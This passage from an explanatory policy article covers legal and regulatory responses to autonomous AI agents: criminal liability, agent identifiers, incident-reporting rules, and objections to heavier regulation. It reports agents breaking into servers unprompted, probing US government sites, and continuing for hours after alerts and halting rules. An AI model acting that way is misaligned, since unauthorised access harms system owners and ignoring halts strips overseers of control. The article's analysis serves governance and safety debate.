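Criminal law is the hardest kind of law to apply to agents. Hacking laws generally require that a person intended to gain access without permission. If a company gives an agent an innocent task and the agent breaks into a server on its own initiative, there may be no person with that intent. A civil negligence claim would not require proof of intent.

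### Identifiers and incident reports

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that agents carry identifiers that other parties can read. An identifier could link to information about the agent, including who operates it and whom to contact if something goes wrong. If the agent on the Medicare website had carried one, the site's operator could have traced it to OpenAI without waiting to be told, and the volunteers who ran the German programming wiki would also have known where to complain.

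Current agents are often hard to recognise. The AI Agent Index found no documentation for 21 of its 30 agents showing that they identify themselves as AI by default. Requiring agents to carry an identifier would help with ordinary ones, but a misbehaving agent could leave its identifier out or copy another's. Websites could refuse visitors without a valid identifier, though this might also shut out people who want to browse anonymously.

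Reporting rules address the delay more directly. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". But the law defines this mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects might not qualify. Under both sets of rules, developers report to public authorities, which doesn't ensure that the owner of the affected website finds out quickly.

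### The case against heavier rules

One objection is that lawmakers may require the wrong safeguards. Anthropic opposes rules that make people approve every action, because they would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents, but the behaviour of experienced users supports it, and so does the number of approvals involved. A person who approves 240 actions an hour has about 15 seconds for each one, and so provides little protection.

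Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published new safety measures in August, September and November, each time in response to something it had learned. A law that copied its August rules would have required people to act within 30 minutes but might not have required a halt system that works when the automatic shutdown fails. Cost is another concern, because a large company can absorb a 20% increase in computation more easily than a small one. Most agents also do work in which mistakes are easy to correct.

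President Trump's objection is about competition. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and wanted to keep its lead over China. This argument against slowing development has some force if rivals don't slow down as well, but it has little bearing on whether a company should have to tell a hospital or a ministry within days that one of its agents broke in.

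Some companies want binding rules of this narrower kind. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, model hosts, businesses that deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. The effect would depend on what counts as secure and who checks. OpenAI had security controls in July and a rule about halting in September, and in both cases its agents kept going for hours after the first alert.
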